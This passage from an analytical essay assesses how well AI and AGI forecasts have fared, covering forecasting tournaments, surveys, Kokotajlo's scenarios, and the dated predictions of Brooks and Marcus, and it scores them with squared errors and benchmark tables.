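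Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument does not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, but someone who forecasts AGI may wait decades to learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress through work and money and can be predicted fairly well, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had done when they wrote in 2012. They noted that mathematicians rarely put dates on such proofs, and that any date would need a much wider margin of error than a forecast about grind. AGI may be even harder to date because nobody knows which insights it needs, whereas mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove.

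### What the failures imply about a new method

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, but this does not show that AGI is far off. If AGI has not arrived, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, whether AGI is days or centuries away. The same was true of predictions of powered flight on the morning of 17 December 1903, just before the Wright brothers' first flight.

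The failures are evidence about the people who make such forecasts. After fifteen failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the sixteenth forecast a 1/17 chance of being right, or about 6 percent. But the rule treats the fifteen as separate trials, and most of them date from before the slump of the 1980s and 1990s, at a time when many forecasters assumed that programs like the General Problem Solver would extend to harder problems. If all fifteen failed because that assumption was wrong, they are closer to a single failure, for which the rule gives 1/3. Neither figure is a serious estimate for any current forecast, but the difference between them shows how much depends on whether the new forecasters are repeating the old mistake.

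Today's advocates are not repeating the error of the 1960s in its original form, because language models acquire by training the knowledge that programmers once had to write down. Nobody had tried this method in 1965, so it was not among the methods that failed then. But advocates may still have a habit that Bar-Hillel described in machine translation, where people who had just solved many problems underestimated the few that remained. That is a good reason to move a confident forecast later and widen its range, but not to be certain that it will fail. Critics made mistakes too. Dreyfus set the limits of chess programs too low, and Lighthill did the same for machines that read handwriting.

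### The 2022 tournament

Anecdotes about famous forecasters leave out the obscure people who were right. A tournament avoids this by asking many people the same questions in advance and counting all the answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

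One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. A common way to score such a forecast is its squared error, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave:

squared error = (1 − *p*)² if the event happens, and *p*² if it does not

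Under squared-error scoring, a perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.95 (0.977²) and the experts 0.84 (0.914²), both very poor results. These scores are close even though the experts had thought the outcome 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had.

One surprise is weak evidence, because a forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. But forecasters were surprised in the same direction by language models' scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

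| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because all of them follow from language models improving faster than people expected. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, so that figure overstates the evidence. Still, both groups erred in the same direction every time, and the superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting records, erred more.

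Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the AI results do not show that AI experts, or optimists, are better forecasters in general. On green technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Specialists may simply expect their own technology to advance quickly, which would have made their 2022 forecasts about AI more accurate.

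Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The result supports extrapolating measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, but it is less useful for forecasting AGI, which has no agreed measure.

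Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose views about the distant future to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would.

A forecasting question that resolves in 2030 is closer to the dispute about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Their squared errors will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he doesn't. Both scores in the second case are excellent, so a single failure of AGI to appear would do little to distinguish someone who thought it almost impossible from someone who thought it a small but real risk.

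### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about how AI would change during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was much more optimistic than the experts in most surveys. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's model o3, announced in December 2024.

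| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
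| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but later corrected the outcome from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low. The group's forecast for Cybench was off by 20 points. Some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, which would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

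Part of the error on revenue came from the survey itself, which used an old number for OpenAI in its starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have raised the true total to about $22 billion, still well short of $30.4 billion. So people who were unusually optimistic about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

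Enthusiasts outside the survey also sometimes overestimated benchmark scores. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of public forecasts with verdicts, includes a forecast that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 percent.

Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had more trouble forecasting 2026. On 14 January, when the record 50 percent time horizon was about five hours, she forecast the longest that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. Her median was 24 hours, to allow for the faster recent trend continuing, and her 80th percentile was 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was consistent with reaching 24 hours by December, but in March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still be failing half of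 all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

METR's November update, which used a new set of tasks, put models such as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 hours. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, Cotra's January median was much too low, and her correction in March may have been too large. The January error came mainly from her choice of trend. She knew that progress might have sped up but gave that possibility too little weight.

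### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Survey averages hide the individual views of the advocates and critics who get the most attention. A fair comparison counts a prediction from either side only if it has a date and someone who disagreed with its author could tell whether it had come true.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. A reader later extracted 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them for *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025):

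| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That is 19 right out of 35, with accuracy falling from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. The reader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some items, such as "the hype is building", are too loose to satisfy the rule, but others were specific and unusual for 2021, such as the amount of computing power that the largest training run of 2024 would use.

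Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had wrongly expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage by 2024 and a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps. He had also expected developers to train AI agents on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. He was right that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering. He says he reached this prediction by asking at each stage what the obvious next step would be, and that he was lucky with some of the exact years.

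*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a riskier forecast. In its scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with actual events and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months (20 / 0.65).

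The story's predictions varied a great deal in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one of the forecasters' projections, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fair one because it compares the results with the forecast as published.

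Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the story's pace. Actual progress may well have caught up somewhat, but the project had also dropped older items from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly, so the new figure is not directly comparable with the old one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times, and news reports often confuse these forecasts with the date in their story, *AI 2027*. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a slightly stronger milestone was 2030. Since the end of 2025, they have forecast when AI will reach a milestone they call Automated Coder, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software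 engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Their next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

Critics can fairly say that a forecast was never very firm if it moves by a year and a half in a few months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

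On the other hand, someone who follows the evidence should move a forecast both earlier and later as the evidence changes. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away at the end of 2025 and little more than two years away in April 2026, whereas a date that was always twenty years away would get one year later every year.

The latest update added two other ways to estimate the date, and they gave similar answers. One starts from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers now work only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take about 44 months. The agreement between the methods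 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the numbers for all of them. The project says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The condition is reasonable, but it makes it harder to show that a forecast was wrong. If no Automated Coder exists in 2030, the forecasters can say that regulation or caution delayed it, and a critic would have to show that neither did.

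### Brooks and Marcus

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that the predictions have held up well and that overall he was a little too optimistic.

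Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". For example, he wrote that robots able to help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed would be in use no earlier than 2028. That prediction is wrong only if such robots are in use before 2028, and it comes true even if they never arrive. A high success rate on predictions of this kind therefore means little unless other people were predicting earlier dates. In 2018 they often were, especially for driverless taxis, and many readers thought Brooks very pessimistic.

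The taxis are also his most doubtful case. Brooks gave 2032 as the earliest year for a driverless service in a major American city that would take passengers wherever they wanted within its area. Waymo, Google's taxi company, appears to offer that already. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, argues that it doesn't count, because remote staff tell the cars what to do when the software can't decide. He has a point about the technology, since during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars requested human help at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. But he introduced this exception only about a year earlier, when the cars were already carrying passengers. He also scores his own predictions, and a stricter judge might count this one as a miss.

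In the same post, he scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. For that prediction he did count Waymo's service, even though it relies on some human help, and he still expects to be right. He also marked as wrong his prediction that there would be frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

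Brooks predicted in 2018 that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on work already published. Language models fit that well, although he admits he had no idea it would be them. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, which he now considers too optimistic. He made no dated predictions about when software would write programs or prove theorems, so his record is good evidence about robots and cars but weak evidence about AGI in the sense of most intellectual work. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's record, since his forecasts were better for software than for chip factories. Kokotajlo rejects the general conclusion that he overestimates progress in the physical world, and points out that he also predicted that there would be no self-driving cars.

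Gary Marcus's record is harder to judge. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared within about a year, and many people count the essay as a failed prediction. Marcus replies that he meant a wall in reliability and reasoning, where models did keep making errors. The dispute can't be settled because the title gives no date or measure of progress. His complaint in January 2025 that the faults of language models had no principled solution can't be settled for the same reason.

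In May 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage on ten tasks, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Both bets meet the rule, but neither is due yet. So neither Marcus nor the people who disagree with him have a result yet on the predictions that would count most.

### Claims that nobody can score

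A vague claim is more likely to be true than a precise one, as Lifland told AXRP when he explained why *AI 2027* contains so much detail. Suppose a story makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true. On average 16 will come true, but the chance that all 20 will is only about 1 percent (0.8²⁰). A critic who rejects the whole story because of one false detail applies a standard that no detailed forecast could meet. Someone who predicts only that AI will transform society within our lifetimes deserves no credit if it does, because the prediction is too vague to carry any risk of being wrong.

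Simon also predicted in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This prediction cannot be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. The same is true of claims that progress is about to slow, if they give no year, and of announcements of AGI that don't define the term.

Even when forecasts specify dates, the share that come true depends on how difficult they were. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An author could have scored higher by predicting only what everyone expected. The reader who graded Kokotajlo's story tried to allow for this by also rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, but that required more guesswork. The tournament handled this better because everyone answered the same questions.

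### From a benchmark score to a date for AGI

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well may still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive. Predicting that date from scores requires an estimate of how fast they will rise and a belief about what score would amount to AGI, and resolved forecasting questions test only the first.

The AI Digest survey provides some evidence that how accurately people forecast benchmark scores has little to do with when they expect AGI. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI also contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI decades later. They disagree more about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI than about how fast the scores will rise. If both correctly predicted every score for the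 next three years, neither would have to change his date for AGI.

The AI Futures Project similarly concedes that it is unclear what value of its favourite measure, time horizon, corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value does. That is partly why it turned to other measures, such as programmers' speed, for which it thinks the threshold is less uncertain.

Forecasts of revenue, and of how much work people hand over to AI, are more relevant to the question than forecasts of test performance because they concern how AI is used. Both optimists and sceptics underestimated revenue for 2025. But a company can earn a lot from a system that does half of a programmer's job, and nobody knows how much revenue would imply that the system could do the whole job.

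The predictions that would settle whether general AI is near are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. As of mid-2026, it found three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade. The essay's AGI forecast and Marcus's bet with Brundage both come due in 2027.
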